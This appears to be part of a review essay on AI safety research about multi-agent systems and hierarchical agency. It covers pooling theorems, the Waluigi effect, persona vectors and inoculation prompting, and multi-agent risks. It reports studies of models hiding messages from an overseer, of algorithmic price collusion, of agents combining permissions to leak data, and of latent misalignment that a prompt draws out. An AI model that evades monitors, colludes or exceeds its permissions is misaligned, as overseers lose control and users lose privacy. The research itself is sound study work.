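An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Suppose two flatmates, Maya and Tom, have to agree on dinner. Maya gives pasta a probability of 0.80, curry 0.19 and fish 0.01. Her welfare is ln 0.80 = −0.22 if they eat pasta, −1.66 if they eat curry and −4.61 if they eat fish.

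The group acts by logarithmic pooling. It multiplies its members' probabilities, each raised to that member's weight, and rescales the results to sum to one:

P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^w₁ · P₂(o)^w₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^wₙ

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and Z normalises the product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' welfare, much like Harsanyi's utility function for a group. But the pool only makes the outcome with the highest sum the most likely, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would always pick it.

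The rule also suits neural networks, most of which compute a score for each possible output, then exponentiate the scores and rescale them. Any way of splitting those scores into a sum therefore corresponds to a logarithmic pool. The rule also gives each member with a positive weight a veto, because if one of them gives an outcome zero probability, the group does too.

### When every member can gain

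Lee and colleagues say that an agent gains from joining a group if its expected welfare is higher when the group's distribution determines the outcome than when its own does. The difference is the *welfare gap*:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

The first term averages agent i's welfare over the group's distribution P, and the second averages it over the agent's own distribution Pᵢ.

Tom likes pasta as much as Maya does but prefers fish to curry. With equal weights, the pool multiplies the square roots of their probabilities. This gives 0.80 for pasta and about 0.044 each for fish and curry, and rescaling these to sum to 1 raises pasta to 0.90.

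| | Pasta | Curry | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Tom | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Linear pool | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Maya's expected welfare rises by about 0.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), from −0.54 to −0.51, and Tom's rises by the same amount. They agree about pasta, and each nearly vetoes the other's second choice.

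If pasta and curry are the only options, they can't both gain. Write xᵢ for the probability that agent i gives to pasta, and x for the pool's. The welfare gap is then

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) · ln[xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)].

With two outcomes, the pooled probability always lies between the two members' probabilities. If Maya gives pasta a probability of 0.8 and Tom gives it 0.6, the pooled probability is about 0.71, so Tom gains 0.04 nats and Maya loses 0.12. If Tom gives pasta only 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.5 and both lose 0.42. Lee and colleagues prove that two members with distinct beliefs can never both gain when there are only two outcomes, whatever their weights.

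The members also cannot all gain under linear pooling, which takes the weighted average of their probabilities. This amounts to picking a member at random and letting that member decide, as in a random ballot where everyone votes for their own favourite. Maya and Tom would each lose about 0.26 nats.

The reason becomes clear when the welfare gap is rewritten as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and KL, which is never negative, measures how far the group's distribution is from the member's. So a member can gain only if the group is more certain than that member. A linear pool of different distributions is always less certain than its members are on average, so at least one member must lose. A logarithmic pool can be more certain than any of its members. In the flatmates' case, Maya's entropy is 0.54 and the pool's is 0.39, and the KL term reduces her gain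 from that difference by 0.12.

With three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which everyone gains, but also many in which not everyone can. Suppose three people each give probability 0.98 to a different dish and 0.01 to each of the other two. Each gains only if the group serves their favourite more than 98% of the time. This can be true of at most one of them, so no choice of weights lets all three gain. Lee and colleagues prove that such incompatible groups exist for any number of agents.

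### From one level to the next

Suppose that Maya is made of two subagents, each with half of her weight. One is lukewarm about pasta, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.475 and 0.025 for the three dishes. The other loves it, with probabilities of about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.003. The logarithmic pool of the two is exactly Maya's distribution. Listing the two subagents instead of Maya in the household's formula gives the same result, because the exponents multiply out. The household can therefore be described at either level without changing its behavior.

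Welfare doesn't carry over in the same way. Maya gains 0.03 nats from the household, but her lukewarm subagent loses 0.05 and her pasta-loving subagent loses 0.25. Lee and colleagues prove that in any group where everyone gains, it is possible to split one of the members so that at least one of the new subagents loses.

These losses are relative to what each subagent would have if it acted alone, which part of a person may not be able to do. Compared with being part of Maya before she met Tom, the pasta-loving subagent gains 0.17 nats from the household and the lukewarm one loses 0.11. The theory doesn't determine which comparison matters.

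If every member of a group gains, then every distribution close enough to the group's pooled distribution also has a decomposition in which every member gains. But when the members are all slightly altered copies of the pooled distribution, their first-order gains and losses cancel, so they can't all gain, except possibly in a special case where these first-order effects are all zero.

### Luigi and Waluigi

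In 2023 Cleo Nardo described the *Waluigi effect*, named after the rival of the video-game character Luigi. Training a language model to have a desirable trait, such as helpfulness, may make it easier for users to bring out the opposite trait with a prompt or a role-play. Lee and colleagues propose a mechanism for this effect.

They treat the model as a pool of personas and assume that training changes only their weights. "Luigi" is a benevolent persona. A persona is opposed to Luigi if its log-probabilities have a negative covariance with Luigi's, where the model's own distribution determines how much each outcome counts. Training raises Luigi's weight by δ, while the model's log-probabilities may change by at most ε, measured as a root mean square. For small changes,

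δ · s² + Σ Δwᵢ · cᵢ ≤ ε · s.

The sum runs over all the other personas. Δwᵢ is the change in persona i's weight, cᵢ is its covariance with Luigi, and s is the standard deviation of Luigi's log-probabilities. If ε is smaller than δ · s, the sum must be negative, so changes in the other personas' weights must offset the extra weight on Luigi.

Suppose a model can give a friendly or a hostile reply. Luigi chooses the friendly one 90% of the time, Waluigi chooses the hostile one 90% of the time, and a neutral persona chooses each half the time. Their weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the model is friendly half the time. If training raises Luigi's weight to 0.4 without changing how often the model is friendly, Waluigi's weight must rise to 0.4 and the neutral persona's must fall to 0.2.

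A user would notice no difference, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why Waluigi should be easier to bring out. It could if we also assume that a prompt can switch Luigi off. The remaining two personas would then be hostile about 72% of the time before the training and 81% after it.

However, a persona other than Waluigi could be the counterweight. If the model had a second persona just like Luigi, training could move weight from one to the other without changing Waluigi's weight. The general inequality allows this because the sum also becomes negative when a friendly persona loses weight.

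To rule that out, the theorem adds a special case in which only Waluigi opposes Luigi and no other persona loses weight. The conditions of this case can't all hold together. The weights sum to one, so if Luigi gains and no other friendly or neutral persona loses, Waluigi's weight has to fall, and the model moves towards Luigi by more than the limit allows. The theorem's conclusion for this case, that Waluigi's weight must rise, does hold in cases like the three-persona example, where the extra weight comes from a neutral persona.

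Most of the result therefore follows from holding the total nearly fixed. If one team in a tug-of-war gains a strong puller and the rope doesn't move, either the other team is pulling harder or someone else on the first team is pulling less. The same is true of any quantities that add up, not just personas.

Developers often penalise a model during fine-tuning for moving far from its earlier behaviour, but they fine-tune it because they want its behaviour to change. If they allow as much change as the extra weight on Luigi would cause, nothing has to offset that weight. Lee and colleagues also justify the limit on change by their result that nearby distributions keep a decomposition in which every subagent gains. But the proof of that result adjusts the subagents and keeps their weights fixed, whereas in the Waluigi theorem only the weights change.

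The condition for being "opposed" is also hard to meet. Maya and Tom disagree about curry and fish, but they count as aligned because they agree about pasta. A helpful persona and a hostile one might count as aligned too, because both would write grammatical English and agree on most next words.

### Drawing out a persona to suppress it

Lee and colleagues also argue that developers can reduce harmful behaviour further by first drawing out the Waluigi persona and then suppressing it than by only strengthening Luigi. They call this "Waluigi shattering". Let p be the probability of a harmful outcome. With a small limit ε on the total change, the largest possible reduction in p is approximately

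ε · ρ · √(p(1 − p)).

Here ρ is the highest correlation that any combination of the available personas can have with the harmful outcome. Suppose p is 10% and ε is 0.1. If ρ is 0.6, the developer can lower p to about 8.2%. If drawing out Waluigi raises ρ to 0.9, the developer can lower p to about 7.3% with the same ε.

This is a first-order claim about small changes, and it needs two conditions that appear in the appendix but not in the main statement. The new persona must not be a combination of the existing ones, and the part of it that is new must correlate with the harmful outcome. Under these conditions, the result follows from geometry, because a developer who can push in one more useful direction can achieve more with a push of the same size. A new benevolent persona that met the same conditions would also help.

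The calculation also leaves out what it takes to draw out Waluigi. Both strategies start from the original model with the same limit on how much it can change, and the new direction is treated as already available. To obtain that direction, a developer would have to train the model towards harmful behaviour, which could use up much of the permitted change or have side effects. The theorem also guarantees only a somewhat larger reduction, so nothing shatters in the ordinary sense.

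### Whether log-probability measures welfare

Lee and colleagues choose log-probability because language models are trained to maximise it. But training adjusts a model's predictions to fit a fixed text, so the model does best by predicting accurately. The welfare gap instead holds an agent's predictions fixed and varies the outcomes, so the agent does best if the outcome it considers most likely always happens.

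This makes certainty valuable in itself. Maya can gain without Tom by squaring her own probabilities and rescaling them. She then eats pasta 95% of the time and gains 0.24 nats, nearly eight times what she gains from the pool. Likewise, someone who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each would count as better off playing rock every time, though anyone who noticed would soon beat them.

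Active inference offers a different measure of welfare, with a risk term that is lowest when outcomes match an agent's fixed beliefs exactly. By that measure, neither Maya nor Tom could gain from any pool that differed from their own distribution, and the theorem that everyone can gain would fail. The two-outcome theorem also depends on the choice of welfare measure. Lee and colleagues begin with a more general model in which agents can value outcomes they don't expect. If one agent expects A but wants B, and the other expects B but wants A, an equal pool gives each outcome half the time and both gain.

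Using one distribution for both beliefs and desires also causes trouble when an agent expects something it doesn't want. A sailor who expects a storm with probability 0.9 would count as better off in the storm than in calm weather. The approach is more natural for a language model's choice of words, where predicting a word and choosing it are the same act. Even there, log-probability measures how typical an output is for a persona, and a further argument is needed to show that the persona benefits from that output.

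### What makes a split real

Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution P that gives every outcome some probability can be split into as many distinct subagents as one likes. With two equally weighted subagents, one can be any distribution Q, and the other is then P²/Q, rescaled. Pooling the two gives P because Q cancels. For example, Q could be a distribution over pirate-style text, so by this standard every language model has a subagent that talks like a pirate and a second subagent that corrects for it.

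Some splits fail the requirement that every subagent gain, but if one split meets it, so do infinitely many others close to it. Lee and colleagues accept that their subagents need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model, and they describe "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names. The paper and its appendices contain proofs and constructed examples, but no test on an actual model.

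A stricter standard would require the same subagents and weights to predict the model's behaviour across many prompts. The pirate would fail it in practice, because his partner has to change with every prompt to cancel him out, and describing the partner is as hard as describing the whole model. This standard is close to Kulveit's test, under which a description in terms of agents is justified only if it is short.

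A follow-up paper, *When Do Transformer Components Compose?* by Ren, Lee and Kondor, measured the welfare gap in trained networks. They divided the components of three language models into groups and called a division feasible if no group had a negative gap. Random divisions were often feasible in Llama 3.1 8B, rarely in Pythia 1.4B and never in Gemma 2 2B. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, found a feasible division in all but one of the conditions they tried on trained models. When they scrambled the models' parameters, both random divisions and the genetic algorithm almost always failed.

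The gap therefore reflects something the networks learned. But Ren and colleagues leave open whether this is a structure of subagents or a broader coherence among the parts. The differences between the models are a reason for caution, as nobody would expect Llama to have many subagents and Gemma hardly any. And if a search can nearly always find a feasible division, finding one doesn't identify *the* subagents of a network.

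Other researchers have looked for separations that a network itself uses. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove that any joint random process can be described as the behaviour of agents interacting in feedback, so this kind of description is as easy to construct as the pirate. But they also trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences produced by interacting agents. The networks represented their beliefs about each agent in a separate part of their internal activity.

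To track ten agents that can each be in one of three hidden states, a network needs 59,048 numbers if it represents every combination, but only 20 if it represents its beliefs about each agent separately. Such a reduction is better evidence for a split than the mere fact that one can be written down. However, these networks were predicting agents outside themselves, and representing ten agents separately does not show that a network is itself made up of ten agents.

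In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee (2026) came closer to putting agents inside a model by training a single language model to carry out internally a debate that would normally take several models. They report that the resulting models did as well as an explicit debate or better, with up to 93% fewer tokens, and that each debater had its own subspace of the internal activity. This shows that training can create separate components for different debaters, but gives little evidence about whether ordinary training does so.

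### Personas inside trained language models

Most empirical work on personas looks for directions in a model's internal activity and doesn't use pooling. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and subtract the average activity in the second case from the average in the first to get a persona vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), activation steering with this vector can strengthen or suppress the trait. The activity at the end of a prompt also predicts how strongly the model's answer will show the trait.

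In 2026 researchers applied the method more widely. *The Assistant Axis* covers 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic", and looks for the main dimensions along which they vary. *Persona Vectors in Games* uses an altruism vector, which points from non-altruistic answers towards altruistic ones, in the model Qwen 2.5-7B.

In these experiments, a trait and its opposite are two ends of one line, so moving towards one means moving away from the other. In the Waluigi theorem, both can gain weight at the same time. The experiments don't support the theorem, but they don't refute it either, because a method that subtracts one persona from the other couldn't reveal two separate components even if the model had them.

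The closest parallel to drawing out a persona and suppressing it is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers ask for the bad behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports training models on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models didn't show broad misalignment without the instruction, but they had still learned it, because the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out and even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

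*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a toy experiment on the traits a model picks up from its training data. The data encouraged answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost all of the playfulness it would otherwise have learned, but almost none of the brevity. In some cases, when a prompt drew out a trait too strongly, training pushed the model away from that trait.

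*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) adds that the prompt must be able to draw out the persona. Its prompts often failed to elicit the bad behaviour, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. After trying ten rephrasings, the researchers found that asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. They cite earlier evidence that inoculation is more effective when the prompt elicits the trait more strongly. This agrees with the suppression theorem, in which a developer can use only the available directions.

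These experiments compare two ways of training on bad data, so they don't test that theorem. A test would have to compare suppressing bad behaviour with strengthening good behaviour under the same limit on total change. The experiments also suggest that suppression hides a persona more than it removes it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unsafe behaviour to an invented word. Without the word, the model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in a multiple-choice personality test. With the word in its instructions, it scored near the top of the scale on all three.

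Training doesn't seem to shift all persona effects in the same direction, either. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures how attributes of a persona, such as gender, shift a model's answers. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning on example answers strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. A pool with many separate weights could fit this result, but it could fit the opposite result equally well.

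Some changes in behaviour may not involve a rival persona. *Social Priors* (2026) trained a model on documents describing people treating each other badly. The model then portrayed users as manipulative in 36% of items, compared with 4% for models trained on other negative material. Limiting how far the model could drift from its usual assistant persona left most of the differences in place. The training seems to have changed the model's beliefs about people more than its own character, a distinction that is hard to express in a theory with one distribution for both beliefs and goals.

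## The research questions these ideas have produced

No experiment could refute the statement that a neural network is a complex system, or that a company is an agent made of agents, so one way to judge the two proposals is to count the questions they have led to whose answers could turn out to be wrong. One such answer is the theorem that two members with distinct beliefs never both gain when there are only two outcomes, which a single counterexample would refute.

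### A test for concrete questions

A research question is concrete if the person asking it can name a quantity to measure or a theorem to prove, describe a procedure, and say in advance which result would count against the idea behind it.

A researcher could ask how many of 50 AI agents will still hold an opinion they wouldn't normally choose if 45 of them start with it, and run a simulation to count them. If the group always drifted back to its usual opinion, that would count against the claim that conformity can trap it. The question "Do groups of AI agents have a life of their own?" doesn't specify a quantity to measure, a procedure for measuring it, or a result that would count against a proposed answer.

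A question can be measurable without being important, such as how often two chatbots agree on a trivial topic. What a group owes its members may matter a great deal, even if nobody can measure the answer yet.

### Failures between AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, has the longest list of candidate questions. Its 44 authors include Kulveit and Gavenčiak. The paper excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, including the ordinary alignment problem.

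They sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In *conflict*, agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when rival shops' pricing programs keep prices high.

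They also describe seven risk factors for these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, difficulty making credible commitments, security weaknesses and emergent agency. Emergent agency, in which harmless systems combine into something with new goals or abilities, is the closest to Kulveit's concerns.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Copies without this fine-tuning failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the fine-tuned pair failed in 31. The design nearly guaranteed this result, since the researchers had trained the two models to do opposite things. But each model was following the rule it had learned, so testing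 it only alongside models with the same training could have missed the problem.

Their experiment on news articles is more informative. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, for example for teenagers or with jokes, and answered the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If every rewrite lost the same proportion of correct answers, each lost only about 6%, which a developer testing a single rewrite might accept. The score doesn't separate facts the model changed from facts it left out, so it measures lost information better than the spread of falsehoods.

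Hammond and colleagues also collect results from other researchers. One group had 15 language models manage shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits, and even the best model avoided collapse only 54% of the time. Another group found that GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time in passing a hidden message to a second model without the overseer noticing, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Economists studying German petrol stations that had adopted pricing algorithms found that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. These results could all have turned out differently, so the questions behind them pass the test.

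Many of the measurements that Hammond and colleagues propose have not been made yet. They want researchers to track what share of interactions in a network takes place between AI systems, and which systems the others depend on. They also ask whether agents rewarded for beating others become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own score. A laboratory could train two sets of agents that differ only in which of these rewards they get, and count how often each set chooses a damaging fight. Equal counts would be evidence against such an effect.

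### Tipping points among learning agents

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, published in June 2025, want to know when learning agents begin to cooperate. Their main motive is sustainability, including the care of fisheries and the climate. Complex-systems scientists usually study agents simple enough for exact mathematics, while researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning train more capable agents in simulations that are hard to interpret. Barfuss and colleagues propose combining the two by replacing the noisy learning process with an equation for its average course:

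Xₜ₊₁(s, a) = Xₜ(s, a) · exp[α · δ(s, a)]/Z

Here X(s, a) is the probability that an agent takes action a in situation s, δ is how much better the action turns out, on average, than expected, α is the learning rate, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose an agent cooperates half the time, α is 1, and δ is 0.2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. After one step, it cooperates 55% of the time.

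In one example, two agents share an environment. Both do better if both cooperate, but each can gain immediately by exploiting the other. Each agent that defects adds 0.1 to the probability that the environment collapses. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 units per step until the environment recovers, which has a 1% chance of happening at each step.

What the agents learn depends on the *discount factor*, the weight an agent gives a reward one step ahead compared with the same reward now. At 0.7, an agent counts the losses from a collapse until recovery as about 5/(1 − 0.99 × 0.7), or 16 units, when deciding. At 0.85, it counts them as about 32. Barfuss and colleagues found that the agents always ended up defecting below 0.7 and cooperating above 0.85. In between, the outcome depended on how they started.

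Whether the two agents cooperated also depended on their history. When the researchers slowly raised the discount factor while the agents kept learning, the pair switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, the pair kept cooperating until about 0.7. De Marzo and colleagues saw a similar effect in groups of language models, which kept an opinion after the agents that had pushed them towards it were gone.

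Learning also slowed down near the tipping point, taking roughly ten times as long at a discount factor of about 0.75 as at high values. Ecologists use this kind of slowing as an early warning of sudden change, and Barfuss and colleagues suggest doing the same for learning agents. An operator could slightly disturb a group of AI agents and measure how long it takes to settle. The warning would be useless if groups often tipped without slowing down first.

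So far the evidence comes from two idealised agents in an environment with two states. Barfuss and a colleague had earlier found that the randomness of real learning algorithms helps agents learn to cooperate, an important effect that the averaged equation leaves out. Barfuss and colleagues think it highly likely that large simulations have similar tipping points, but they list the conditions for them as an open question. They also ask how cooperation can arise in large, mixed groups, and what changes when agents model each other's thinking.

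### One firm under several descriptions

The research group Equilibria Network has proposed a "phylogeny of agents", which starts from the different ways researchers describe the same ant colony. An economist may treat scent trails as prices that draw workers to rich food, a biologist may treat the colony as a single organism, and a cognitive scientist may treat the trails as a form of memory. Equilibria wants to trace how each field arrived at its model, much as biologists trace the descent of species, to learn which models can safely be combined.

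Its main example is a company run entirely by AI agents that counts as aligned under some models and misaligned under others. An economist finds that the company obeys regulations and makes money for its shareholders. A decision theorist finds that its agents pursue exactly the goals they were given. But a researcher who studies cooperation sees that the company is contributing to a race that harms everyone, and a biologist sees that it is so uniform that one shock could ruin it.

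These findings are compatible, however, since a single observer could find the same company lawful, obedient, harmful to others and fragile. The example shows that a company can meet one standard and fail another, which is a useful warning against checking only one, but it doesn't show that the verdict depends on what kind of agent the company is.

The proposal doesn't yet pass the test, but researchers could make it concrete. Specialists from each field could model the same group of AI agents and predict how it would respond to a sudden change, such as losing its main supplier. If one field's model always predicted best, there would be little reason to map the others. A family tree may also be the wrong shape for the map, because fields borrow from each other. For instance, John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory in 1973 to explain why animals hold back in fights.

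### Systems that change the world around them

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) object to training AI systems as if nobody will react to them, an approach they call solipsistic. Its standard mathematical model has fixed probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ when the system takes action a in state s. Once people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to the system's policy π, these become P_π(s′ | s, a), which depend on the policy. Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting difference between performance on historical data and performance in use the *train-test-deploy gap*.

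One of their examples is AI assistants that make phantom restaurant bookings. Suppose a town has 100 tables and 60 parties who want dinner, and each party's assistant tries to hold three tables so its user can choose later. The first 33 assistants take 99 tables and the next takes the last one. If nobody cancels in time, 26 parties get no table while 66 tables stay empty. Testing one assistant alone would not have revealed this problem, because it would have appeared to serve its user very well.

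A company could in principle measure the gap by releasing a system in some randomly chosen towns, keeping it out of others, and comparing its performance in use with its predicted performance on data from the towns without it. Trivedi and colleagues also predict that the more aggressively a system exploits old patterns, the faster others adapt and make those patterns useless. This prediction would be wrong if aggressive and cautious versions lost their advantage at the same rate.

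Their claim about superintelligence is much harder to test, and some evidence complicates it. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which populations of language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents inherited successful strategies. Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, while Gemini models often cooperated less than 60% of the time. If both came from what Trivedi and colleagues call the dominant paradigm, that paradigm alone doesn't determine how cooperative a model is. But the game had fixed rules, whereas Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the wider process by which a society settles on good arrangements.

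In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building AI systems from deliberately limited agents. For example, no single agent in an office assistant should combine access to private data with the ability to read untrusted web pages and send messages freely to the outside world. They accept that such a system will have less general ability for the same computing power. A developer could compare the system with a single large model on the same tasks and count leaks of private data. The danger is that the agents could combine their permissions and leak what none of them could leak alone. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents have already pooled their discoveries when their designers didn't expect it.

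### The questions compared

The last column of the table asks whether someone needed the complex-systems or hierarchical-agency framing to think of the question.

| Question | Who asked it | What they did | Result | Framing needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does conformity trap a group of models? | De Marzo and colleagues | Measured responses to majorities and simulated groups | A formula separated groups that stayed trapped from groups that recovered | No: physicists use the same formula for magnets |
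| Does group size change which convention wins? | Flint and colleagues | Ran a naming game on four models | Yes, for some pairs of words | No: the game is an older model of conventions |
| Can every member gain from joining a group? | Lee and colleagues | Proved theorems about pooled distributions | Never with two outcomes, sometimes with three or more | Yes, largely |
| Do the parts of a trained network gain from being combined? | Ren and colleagues | Searched three language models for suitable divisions | Usually found one, but its meaning is unclear | Yes |
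| Do drivers with different conventions clash? | Hammond and colleagues | Simulated 40 scenes | Failures rose from 2 to 31 | No: game theorists study conventions |
| When do learning agents switch to cooperation? | Barfuss and colleagues | Analysed a two-agent model | Tipping points between 0.7 and 0.85 | Partly: they combine complex systems with machine learning |
| How could an AI company lose control of an agent? | Carlucci and colleagues | Applied hazard analysis to public documents | About 50 possible problems, none confirmed | No: safety engineers developed the methods |
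| Does a system's release undermine its own performance? | Trivedi and colleagues | Defined the gap and argued from examples | No measurement of their own | No: economists know the problem |
| Can one firm be both aligned and misaligned? | Equilibria | Described an imaginary firm | No measurement | Partly |
| When is a whole kind to its parts? | Kulveit | Gave examples and requirements for a theory | No agreed measure | Yes |
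| Which changes to a person's values are fair? | Kulveit and Hadshar | Analysed imagined cases | No agreed measure | Partly: philosophers have long asked this |

The conformity thresholds and the pooling theorems are the clearest results, though neither shows how often real deployments go wrong. Hazard analysis has a well-developed method but needs data that companies mostly keep private. Studying the train-test-deploy gap requires a company willing to withhold a product from some of its customers.

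A group's kindness to its members can be hard to measure. A group could count as kind if no member loses by joining, and the welfare gap from the pooling theorems is a possible measure of that loss. The gap can be calculated precisely, but the theory doesn't determine whether to use a member's distribution from before or after the group changes it. Suppose a woman gives an independent life a probability of 0.9 and life in a commune 0.1, while a cult gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Judged by her original distribution, she loses about 1.76 nats by joining. If the cult then converts her, so that her distribution matches its own, her loss by the new distribution is zero.

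Deciding which changes to a person's values are fair raises the same problem. A researcher could count a change as fair only if the person approves of it both beforehand and afterwards. This would rule out the cult, but also much of education, which often gives people interests they wouldn't have chosen in advance. An experimenter could still measure changes without judging their fairness, by recording which of a user's interests fade during months of advice from an AI assistant.

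### How much the framing contributed

A sceptic could conclude from the table that the productive questions come from statistical physics, game theory and safety engineering, and owe little to talk of complex systems or superagents. The history supports this. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) surveyed ways to design large groups of learning agents with little central control, using a single "world utility" function to rate how well the whole group did. That work already concerned the relation between a whole and its parts, more than twenty years before the Prague group existed.

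But the world utility in that work is given from outside, so Wolpert and Tumer could set aside the questions of where a group's goal comes from and whether the group should change what its members want. These are the questions Kulveit considers neglected.

A defender of the framing could reply that the formula for magnets is old, and that before anyone applied it to language models, someone had to suspect that models which pass their tests individually might go wrong as a group. This is plausible but hard to confirm. Cheap, capable language models became available only recently, and physicists who study opinions might have experimented on them anyway. Kulveit and Gavenčiak's part in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* shows that the communities overlap, but many of their 42 co-authors work in fields such as game theory and multi-agent learning, where researchers had their own reasons to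 ask these questions. Early drafts and grant proposals may hold better evidence of where each question came from.

The pooling theorems are the strongest argument for this framing. Statisticians had long combined experts' forecasts by multiplying their probability distributions, but they had little reason to ask whether each expert was better off as a result. That question arises naturally once someone treats the distributions as agents and their combination as another agent.

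The sceptic is therefore mostly right about the methods, and particularly about the complex-systems proposal. Hierarchical agency has produced more questions that researchers in other fields were not already asking, but several concern things nobody can yet measure.

### The size of the effort

Results may be scarce partly because few people work on these questions. The 2025 shallow review, a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 5 to 10 full-time researchers work on the agenda it calls *Aligning what?*. This agenda covers alternatives to aligning individual AI systems, including work on institutions, markets, cultures and the drives within one AI. The review lists Ngo, Kulveit, the AI Objectives Institute, Full Stack Alignment, and Emmett Shear and his company Softmax under this agenda.

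The estimate is in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on the agenda count as one. The reviewers don't explain how they made it, and it's unclear exactly whose work counts. They list *Collective cooperative intelligence* among the agenda's outputs, and that paper has 14 authors, most of whom presumably spend much of their time on other subjects. The entry doesn't mention De Marzo's group, METR or the safety engineers who study AI companies. The estimate is therefore a rough count of the people looking for a different picture of alignment, and is far too low as a count of everyone who studies groups of AI agents.

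Even in the wider field, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported that few studies had specifically addressed value alignment in systems of several language-model agents. Their paper, *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, drew on more than 200 publications. Both counts predate the attack on Hugging Face, which may have drawn more researchers to the subject.

With so few people at work, the lack of a formalism for hierarchical agency is only weak evidence that none exists.
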